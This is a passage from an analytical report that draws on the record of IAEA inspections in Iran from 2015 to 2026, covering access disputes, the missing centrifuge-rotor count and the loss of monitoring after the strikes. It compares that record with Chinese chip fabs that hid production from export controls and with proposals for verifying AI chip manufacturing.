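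To build a second Fordow, Iran would therefore have had to hide its own supply of unrecorded uranium, a plant to convert it into gas, a workshop with rotor-making machines, and a site to run the centrifuges. If each had a 60% chance of escaping notice, and the chances were independent, all four would stay hidden only about 13% of the time. They probably would not be independent, since a government that hides one site well may be good at hiding others, but each operation would still give inspectors another opportunity to discover the program. Proposals to monitor chipmaking tools rely on the same reasoning.

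The weak point was the initial count of centrifuge rotors. Inspectors had seen little of their production since 2006, so they could not be certain that Iran had declared every rotor made before the deal, and cameras in the workshops could not show parts that had left years earlier.

Iran could also have avoided the cameras by buying parts or machines abroad, and the purchasing channel addressed that risk. A government that wanted to sell Iran a listed item had to submit the sale to the Security Council, and a working group of the deal's participants reviewed it. The list included dual-use goods, many of which the Additional Protocol's export reports don't cover. The channel made enforcement simpler, because buying a listed item outside it was a violation whatever Iran meant to do with the item. Iran also had to let the IAEA check the places where it used specifically nuclear items, and let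 exporting countries check the use of dual-use ones.

The deal set deadlines for resolving disputes over access. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared location, Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a commission of the eight participants (the seven countries and the European Union) had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision together. Continued refusal could lead to "snapback", a procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. North Korea and Syria had faced no comparable procedure when they turned inspectors away.

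### The compliance record and the critics

The deal took effect on 16 January 2016. Until July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, official reports from the IAEA, the United Nations, the European Union and the remaining participants indicated that Iran was meeting its commitments. There were small exceptions, such as two occasions in 2016 when the IAEA found that Iran held slightly more than the permitted 130 tonnes of heavy water. Iran shipped the excess abroad both times. In March 2018 Amano said that inspectors had been able to visit every location they needed to see.

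This is good evidence about the declared stocks and centrifuges, which inspectors could measure, but weaker evidence that Iran had no hidden plant. The IAEA never took an access dispute far enough to test the 24-day procedure.

Critics considered 24 days too long. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, accepted that Iran could not erase a large nuclear facility in that time, but feared that it could clear out smaller operations. Ernest Moniz, the physicist and US energy secretary who helped negotiate the deal, replied that traces of uranium would remain. The Kalaye Electric case supports his argument, since inspectors found uranium there five months after their first visit, despite the renovation. The critics could point to Lavizan-Shian, a Tehran site that Iran razed before inspectors took samples in 2004. The inspectors found no nuclear material, but the IAEA said the demolition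 would have made any nuclear material there very difficult to detect.

Sampling could reveal little about bomb design, which need not involve uranium. The deal banned several activities useful for that work, such as certain computer modelling, but it was unclear how inspectors would check. ElBaradei had said in 2005 that the IAEA had no general mandate to look for every computer study on weapons. Before the deal took effect, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, and the Board then closed the matter. Critics thought the Board had closed it without a full account from Iran. In April 2018 Israel presented records of the effort that its agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse. Defenders of the deal answered that the records mostly described old work and showed no breach of the new limits, though they did show how much Iran had withheld.

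The most lasting objection was to the expiry dates. Once the limits on centrifuges ended, Iran could legally build a large enrichment industry, and a small diversion would be harder to notice within it. Supporters replied that the monitoring of rotors and uranium would outlast the limits. They also pointed out that Iran had promised to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which would have no end date if Iran's parliament approved it.

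President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, citing the expiry dates, the inspection terms and the Israeli documents. At the time, IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits.

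## 2018 to 2026: Iran withdraws access

Inspections continued after the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year and applied the Additional Protocol until February 2021. During those years, inspectors investigated places where Iran might have kept undeclared nuclear material. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), from 2002 to 2015 inspectors had looked into Iran's undeclared work, then paused until the new investigation began in 2019.

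### Uranium at places Iran had not declared

Some of the leads probably came from Israel, whose agents had taken Iran's old weapons records from Tehran. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. The IAEA (2025), more guardedly, attributes its questions to its own "evaluations" and says it gave Iran the detailed information behind them. Iran's foreign ministry accused Israel of giving the agency false information (VOV, *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities*).

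Inspectors got into Turquzabad in 2019 but waited longer to see Varamin and a site that the IAEA calls "Marivan". The agency put its questions to Iran in 2019, but the two sides agreed on access only on 26 August 2020, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. The first visit followed within weeks. The 24-hour notice rule was little help during those months, because the protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute over whether a visit should happen. Iran had razed a fourth site, Lavizan-Shian, years earlier, leaving little to sample.

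The samples from Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, where Iran had declared no nuclear material, all contained particles of processed uranium. Iran said in its official reply in 2025 that its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or another "malicious act" had contaminated the sites. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors could test Iran's explanation about imported parts by comparing particles from the site with samples from Pakistan. A claim of sabotage is harder to test unless the state hands over its evidence, and the IAEA complained in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had still not given technically credible explanations.

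In that report, dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). According to The Jerusalem Post, the operators of Varamin had sorted its containers into five "essential" and eight "nonessential" ones, and one of the essential containers held small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Nobody outside Iran knows where the items from Turquzabad are now.

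Most of this work was old. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* described the IAEA's findings as clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but not as evidence of a current secret programme. Iran objected that the Board had already closed the issue of Iran's past activities in December 2015. That objection is somewhat persuasive for weapons research but much less so for uranium, because any undeclared uranium left over from the programme still exists, and Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to account for that material however long ago the experiments ended.

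### The end of the protocol and the cameras

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, the rule on reporting new plants early. Two months earlier, Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring this step unless the country got relief from sanctions. Because Iran had never ratified the protocol, it could stop without formally withdrawing.

Inspectors then stopped receiving the protocol's expanded declarations and could no longer make complementary access visits. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges. In 2023 Iran announced plans for new reactors but did not send the IAEA early designs for them. The IAEA has said that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

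The comprehensive safeguards agreement remained in force, however, and inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there, so they still had good knowledge of the known stock even as they knew less about everything else. By November 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, thought inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving assets to undeclared facilities.

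Under a temporary arrangement, cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording while Iran held the recordings. If Iran had handed over a complete set, inspectors could have filled much of the gap. Iran removed cameras in 2022, after which there was no footage to recover.

### Why inspectors cannot fully repair a gap

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record showing that the items inspectors counted or measured have not been altered or moved since. Seals and cameras maintain it between visits. If a seal on a uranium cylinder breaks, inspectors can weigh the cylinder and sample its contents again, but they cannot count centrifuge rotors that left a workshop while it was unmonitored.

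The arithmetic is simple, but one of the numbers has to come from the state:

*hidden rotors = rotors at the last count + rotors made since − rotors broken − rotors shown to inspectors*

Suppose inspectors counted 10,000 rotors before they lost access. When they return, Iran shows them 15,000 working rotors and the remains of 1,000 broken ones, and says it made 6,000 in the meantime, which accounts for all 16,000. But if Iran actually made 8,000 and the other 2,000 are somewhere else, the inspectors would see the same rotors and wreckage.

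Inspectors could look for evidence of the difference in raw material purchases, factory records, wear on the machines and interviews with staff. This might narrow the range considerably, but Iran would control most of that evidence. Rotors also contain no equivalent of the americium that let laboratories date North Korea's plutonium. After a long gap, inspectors can establish a new starting count and watch production from then on, but they will remain uncertain about what left the workshop before they returned.

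This uncertainty matters more because of the uranium Iran accumulated. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had the following stock.

| Form and enrichment | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| **Total** | **9,874.9** |

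Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and estimated the rest from plant records. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium that far. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg. After losses in further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes very little work. Producing one significant quantity from 60% material would take roughly 85 separative work units, compared with about 5,400 from natural uranium. A hidden hall of 200 early-model centrifuges, each producing 0.8 units a year, could supply those 85 units in about six months, and Iran has faster models. Inspectors could rule out such a hall by counting centrifuges only if they knew Iran's total to within about 200.

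### The finding and the attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned the old locations rather than the stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors were still measuring. The Board put off deciding when to make any report to the Security Council.

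Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA's evidence did not require a military response. The Arms Control Association had concluded from the same 31 May report that a new nuclear deal was urgently needed.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended inspections there. The IAEA stopped verification when the attacks started and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time. Inspectors had a good estimate of the stock on 13 June but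 could not establish how much survived or where Iran had put it.

The attacks also prevented the first inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June and inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that the bombing targeted, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

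### Negotiating a return, July 2025 to February 2026

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. Iran cited its safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On the first day of the bombing, Grossi had told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. He also maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

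In September 2025, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared sites. By November, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran did let inspectors into the undamaged facilities, and Newsday reported that by late February 2026 they had visited each at least once, except for a power plant still under construction.

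The damaged sites remained closed. In early February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. When the agency asked to go in, Iran answered that "illegal military attacks" had hit both the tunnels and the new enrichment plant. Iran had already called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

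The IAEA then offered to examine the plant's design at another location, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. This weakened the argument that a visit would be physically dangerous, since nobody would have had to enter a bombed tunnel. Iran was negotiating indirectly with the United States at the time, and Grossi attended two rounds of those talks in Geneva as an adviser. On 28 February, two days after the second of those rounds, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its verification work for a second time.

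### The war and the interim deal of 2026

During the new war the IAEA again had to rely on satellite images. In March it saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power reactor from 1 to 3 June, but Iran sent no information about its other declared facilities. The IAEA reported that it could not verify the size of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had suspended enrichment and reprocessing. The Daily Herald notes that the agency's guidelines call for inspectors to check highly enriched uranium every month, and they had not checked Iran's for almost a year.

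In mid-June the presidents of Iran and the United States signed an interim deal. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, the United States was to waive sanctions, and the two countries had 60 days to negotiate a wider agreement. Grossi said that under the text the IAEA would supervise the nuclear work, and he inferred that inspections had to follow (ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026)).

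Within days, the two governments disagreed about whether inspectors could return. US vice president JD Vance said Iran would let them back in. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it had no plans for the agency to inspect the damaged facilities (AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026)). Other Iranian officials indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal lifted sanctions. Grossi said inspectors would first check whether their old seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)).

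The inspectors never got that far. By Iran's account, the United States broke the deal and resumed its attacks three weeks after the signing.

### The referral and Iran's case for refusing

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The 2006 referral led to a series of UN sanctions. The council suspended them under the 2015 deal, and they returned in 2025 after talks on restoring the deal failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China reject the sanctions' return through the deal's snapback procedure, and they could veto any new measures. The council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely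 symbolic.

On the day of the vote, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA set out the legal case for refusing access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argues that treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation that events have made impossible to meet, and that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. He points out that the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors for safety reasons, and says the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material in Iran.

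The IAEA cannot detect diversion from a stock it has not seen since June 2025, which weakens the point about diversion. The safety argument is reasonable for a collapsed tunnel during a war, but it does not explain why Iran has not supplied the written account of its uranium that its safeguards agreement also requires. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is withholding access at least partly as a bargaining tool. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, citing Grossi, said in November that no technical reason currently kept inspectors out.

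Iran's better argument is that it fears further attacks. In a statement to IAEA members before the Board met on 19 November, it said it had no solid guarantee that inspectors' findings would not reach the United States, a Board member, and help it choose targets. Iran also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). This objection applies to a written report as much as to a visit, since either could reveal where the uranium is.

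In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed facilities that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited for years. There is no public evidence that either country relied on confidential inspection data, but the inspectors' measurements are still the best evidence of what was there. A government that expects another attack has a reason to keep the location of its remaining nuclear material secret, even if it has no plan to build a bomb. Without the inspections Iran is refusing, outsiders cannot distinguish that motive from an intention to build one.

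In the quarter before the November meeting, inspectors visited only Bushehr. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency had asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back into the other sites. Talks between Iran and the United States were still deadlocked at the time.

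## 2019 to 2026: chip production hidden from export-control authorities

No country has agreed to declare its chip fabs to inspectors, so none has broken an agreement by hiding one, as Syria did with its reactor. The closest comparable case is the attempt by the United States and its allies since 2019 to stop China making advanced chips. American officials have had no right to enter Chinese fabs, but have had to work out which ones make these chips, and Chinese companies have had good reason to mislead them.

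Unlike a state under nuclear safeguards, China never accepted the export controls or agreed to inspection. Making AI chips is legal in China, so a Chinese fab that doesn't disclose what it makes breaks no commitment. Any breach of American law would come from supplying the fab with restricted machines or making restricted chips abroad for a banned customer.

### What companies had a reason to hide

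Some controls cover all of China. The Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV machines there since 2019, and the United States has barred a longer list of advanced tools since October 2022. Other controls depend on the buyer. American companies may not sell even ordinary tools to a fab that makes processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. They also need a licence, often unobtainable, to supply organisations on the Entity List, a US government register of restricted buyers. Japan and the Netherlands restrict less, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), congressional testimony by a former official who worked on the controls. Their companies can still sell many ordinary tools to listed fabs and send engineers to maintain them.

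A fab that stays off the list and says it makes older chips can therefore import almost anything except the tools barred country-wide. This gives its owners a reason to hide who controls it and which generation of chips it makes.

The most valuable tools still on sale are immersion lithography machines. They use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, and sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. A fab can print finer patterns than one exposure allows by exposing the critical layers two to four times (multi-patterning). China bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

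### Fabs under other names and the wafer bridge

Nikkei Asia and Bloomberg reported on a network of fabs linked to the Chinese technology company Huawei before the research firm SemiAnalysis mapped it in detail. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) used corporate links and satellite images to connect Huawei with fabs that operated under other names. One was Pengjin High-Tech, nominally a gallium nitride chip start-up, which was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced processors. Pengjin could import nearly all the equipment that PXW could not, because only PXW was on the Entity List.

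Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. They knew where they had delivered it but not necessarily where it went next, because a buyer could take delivery at a warehouse and later move the machine into any fab.

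The evidence that Huawei controls these fabs is stronger than the evidence that they share tools. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, inferred the sharing from the fabs' ownership and location, but did not trace a particular machine from an unlisted building to a listed one. Despite the publicity, McGuire could still name several Huawei affiliates missing from the Entity List in November 2025, some of them across the street from listed fabs.

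SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between two of its fabs so that they can work as a single plant. The US regulated the fabs separately. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced processors, while the other could import tools because it officially ran only older processes. A wafer from the listed fab could in principle cross the bridge for one step on an imported machine and then return. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, but officials outside the building had no way to rule it out.

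The Additional Protocol applies to every building on a nuclear site. A similar rule for chip production would cover the buildings at both ends of the bridge, but it might not cover a separately owned fab across a public road unless the agreement defined a site by what moves between buildings.

Official descriptions of a process can also mislead. The 2022 US rules restricted the memory maker CXMT because of the spacing of features on its chips. In 2023, a new formula put the same process just outside the limit, and CXMT renamed it from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. If an agreement relied on the names of process nodes, chipmakers could relabel their processes in the same way, so inspectors would need to measure the chips.

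### What a teardown can identify

Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone in late August 2023 without saying who had made the main processor. Within days, TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses electronics, had taken a phone apart and identified SMIC as the processor's manufacturer. SMIC had used its N+2 process, which SemiAnalysis places in the seven-nanometre class.

In a teardown, analysts remove the chip's packaging and photograph its layers under electron microscopes. They measure the spacing of the transistors and wires and compare it with the spacing in chips from known processes. Each manufacturer's process leaves recognisable dimensions and structures, so a teardown can expose a false account of a chip's origin, much as analysis of North Korea's plutonium exposed discrepancies in the country's declaration.

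SMIC had already sold seven-nanometre chips in 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), but the phone showed that it could supply a mass-market product. A later SemiAnalysis teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found that SMIC was still advancing without EUV by using more elaborate multi-patterning.

Teardowns are limited as a way to find uncertified fabs because analysts need a sample, which is easy to get when a company sells the chip in shops and much harder when every chip goes into a closed government data centre. A single chip also cannot show how many others exist or which of a company's buildings made it.

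### TSMC's unintended customer

The largest known supply of processors that Huawei obtained in breach of the controls came from TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die, and the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

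*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size, so TSMC would have processed about 36,000 wafers even if every die had worked. The report also puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and forecasts 805,000 for 2025. Together, these would need roughly two million dies, because each of the newer Ascend 910C accelerators contains two. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied nearly all of Huawei's accelerators for those two years, although Huawei also used dies from SMIC.

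An accurate count of those wafers at TSMC would not have revealed the deception, because the false information was about the customer. A registry that recorded only production volumes and declared buyers would have missed it too. However, TSMC had the design files, and comparing them with Huawei's known chips might have exposed the order before the wafers left the fab.

Huawei also needed foreign memory. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent China seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, after the US announced new controls but before they took effect. Once the controls were in force, they report, intermediaries packaged the restricted memory with non-functional chips so that it entered China as part of what looked like a finished product. They believe their reporting ended that scheme.

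### China's EUV machine

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' sources, cited in Jacobs' *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, said the team finished it in early 2025 and that it takes up nearly a whole factory floor. According to Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on the prototype under false names and used parts from older ASML machines.

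A year before the report, ASML's chief executive had said China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's best technology. The prototype does not disprove that forecast. It had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). NewsX reports that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

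China has since become more open about its ambitions. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that the country was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years, but its reported performance is far below what a commercial fab needs. Such announcements can exaggerate a programme's progress, and South Korean specialists interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* suggested that they may serve to attract funding or persuade Washington to relax its controls.

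In a series of meetings reported in June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick made a separate allegation, telling ASML executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any parts specially designed for one. The company argues that an EUV machine could hardly be moved or run without its knowledge, because it is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

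ASML has a commercial interest in the denial, but its argument is persuasive for a complete, working machine, and less so for individual parts, which someone could have resold after ASML shipped them to another country. American officials have published no evidence, citing the sensitivity of their information. In Iraq in 2002, the IAEA could visit the places that governments named, but no neutral body has the right to search China for the machine.

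China is also replacing imported DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that production had begun, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned in 2026. The target is about five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese model depends on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. For now, records from foreign suppliers should still cover most of the lithography machines in Chinese fabs, but they will cover fewer if domestic production grows.

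### How many AI chips China makes

Most public estimates concern Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues estimated a far higher number, and the research group Epoch AI later arrived at a similar one.

| Source | Year covered | Estimate | What it counts |
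|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | Up to 200,000 | AI chips Huawei could make |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Accelerators shipped, including those with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Accelerators produced |
| American Enterprise Institute | 2026 | 1.6 million | Processor dies Huawei aims to make |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators produced |

Kessler may not have been counting accelerators with TSMC dies, which would explain part of the fourfold gap for 2025. The two figures for 2026 differ by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million accelerators, while the other is 1.6 million dies, which would make only 800,000 accelerators because Huawei's current models contain two processor dies each.

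Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. That is less than 4% of its estimate for Nvidia, or at most 6% at the extremes of its uncertainty. The comparison is of theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, and it is also where forecasts have gone wrong. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could not make even a million accelerators in 2026. They expected Chinese memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's figure for accelerators using Chinese high-bandwidth memory is similar, at about 240,000, but it adds others:

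| Memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Older foreign stock, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled memory | 80,000 |

Huawei designed one version of its new chip around slower, more plentiful memory, and Epoch AI expects that version to make up half of the total. Inspectors who estimated AI chip production from high-bandwidth memory alone would miss that version. They would also have to count other memory, which is harder because phones and computers use it too.

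Yield, the share of dies that work, is another large unknown. The American Enterprise Institute says that SMIC's five-nanometre process, which does not use EUV, may yield as little as 20%. A press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki put the expected yield at about 30%. Neither figure comes from an independent count inside the fab, and analysts disagree about which SMIC process should be called five-nanometre.

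Inspectors with an exact count of SMIC's wafers could not work out the number of AI chips unless they also knew what was printed on the wafers. Epoch AI puts each die in Huawei's new accelerator at about 400 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for roughly 140. To get three million working dies, SMIC would need about 107,000 wafers at a 20% yield, or 71,000 at 30%. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. AI chips would then take 10% to 15% of that capacity, and phone processors and other products would use much of the rest.

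Counting lithography machines gives a still looser limit. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that the immersion lithography machines China bought in 2024 alone could support several million seven-nanometre wafers, several times SMIC's estimated annual capacity. The machines would reach that theoretical ceiling only if they ran almost continuously on advanced chips, and many of them make older ones.

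### Known buildings and unknown buildings

In the cases of the fabs and TSMC, outsiders knew the building existed but had a false or incomplete idea of what happened inside it.

| Case | Hidden fact | Time before it became public | Source of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei-linked fabs | Who controlled them | About a year, until press reports in 2023 | Reporting, corporate links and satellite images |
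| SMIC's joined fabs | Whether advanced production used the second fab's tools | Still unresolved | Analysts described the bridge in 2024 |
| Huawei's phone processor | SMIC's production of it | Until days after the phone went on sale | Teardown |
| TSMC-made dies | The final customer | Start unclear; public in October 2024 | Teardown |
| EUV prototype | The project and its staff | Less than a year after completion | People who spoke to Reuters |

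The laboratory in Shenzhen is probably a similar case, since a large building in a major city is visible even when its purpose is secret. North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon was also inside a building that satellites had photographed for years. A complete map of industrial buildings would have helped little in such cases, because to learn what a building was for, outsiders needed a product to take apart, a person willing to talk, or the right to go inside.

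None of the known cases involves a working fab in an unnoticed building. As with secret nuclear plants, this is only weak evidence that no such fab exists. The known cases also tend to be the ones that were easier to discover. Huawei sold its phones to the public, and its fab network bought enough equipment to stand out among the world's largest customers. A small fab that bought second-hand tools and sent its chips to a single government data centre would have left outsiders much less evidence to find.

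The companies involved may not have tried as hard to hide as a government breaking a treaty would. A Chinese fab needed only enough ambiguity for foreign suppliers to keep selling to it legally, and the bridge between SMIC's buildings stayed in plain view. But American officials had fewer powers than treaty inspectors would have. They could not demand production records, take sample wafers or cross the street to check whether Pengjin's tools were still there.

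## 2023 to 2026: proposals for finding undeclared chip fabs

Since 2023, several researchers have asked what powers treaty inspectors would need to find hidden chip production. Baker, then at Stanford University, drew most fully on the nuclear record. Baker's 2023 study reviewed how governments checked compliance with nuclear agreements and how violations came to light, then sketched a similar system for AI chips.

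### Who located the undeclared nuclear sites

Baker identified four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and examined what prompted the investigations.

| Country | What mainly led inspectors to the sites |
|---|---|
| Syria | Intelligence tips, after Israel had bombed the reactor |
| North Korea | Intelligence tips from the United States |
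| Iran | Intelligence tips about the first two sites; Iran reported Fordow itself, apparently after learning that Western agencies had found it |
| Iraq | Inspections under special powers from the Security Council |

In all four cases, the IAEA did not find the sites mainly through its own processes under a safeguards agreement or an Additional Protocol. The experts Baker read agreed that national intelligence agencies play the main role in finding secret sites.

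The tally has limits, some of which Baker points out. Almost all of the evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so it describes the older system better than the current one. Baker left out Libya, South Korea and Yugoslavia, which also pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT, because inspectors there visited no facility while it was still secret.

The tally also records who located the sites, not who showed that a declaration was false. In North Korea, the IAEA's laboratory tests contradicted the government's account before American photographs showed where to look. Routine inspections at certified fabs could likewise give inspectors a reason to search, even if an intelligence agency had to tell them where.

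Baker also considers why inspectors would still be needed if intelligence agencies find the sites. One reason is that other governments may not trust an agency that keeps its methods secret and serves one country, and would more easily accept a finding by an international body. Inspectors can also discover that a tip is wrong, as they did in Iraq in 2003. Baker compares this division of labour to pooled testing for a disease, in which a cheap test covers many people and a more precise one checks the few it flags.

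### Baker's checks for each route to hidden chips

Baker's hypothetical agreement would require each state to report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of its most advanced AI chips to an international organisation. The state would report the machines that make those chips in the same way. Baker presents the design as a demonstration that nuclear methods could be adapted to chips and does not recommend it as policy. The design covers three ways of making chips secretly.

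| Route | Checks at the fab | Checks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output at a declared fab | Instruments that record how much the machines produce; searches of shipments leaving the site | The fab's purchases of materials |
| Undeclared machines at a declared fab | Searches for extra machines and hidden rooms; checks on machines entering and chips leaving | The fab's purchases of materials and machines |
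| Undeclared fab | None until someone identifies the site | National technical means; suppliers' sales records; challenge inspections |

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools for checking compliance with a treaty. A challenge inspection is a visit to a place that another member of the agreement finds suspicious. The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows such visits at short notice.

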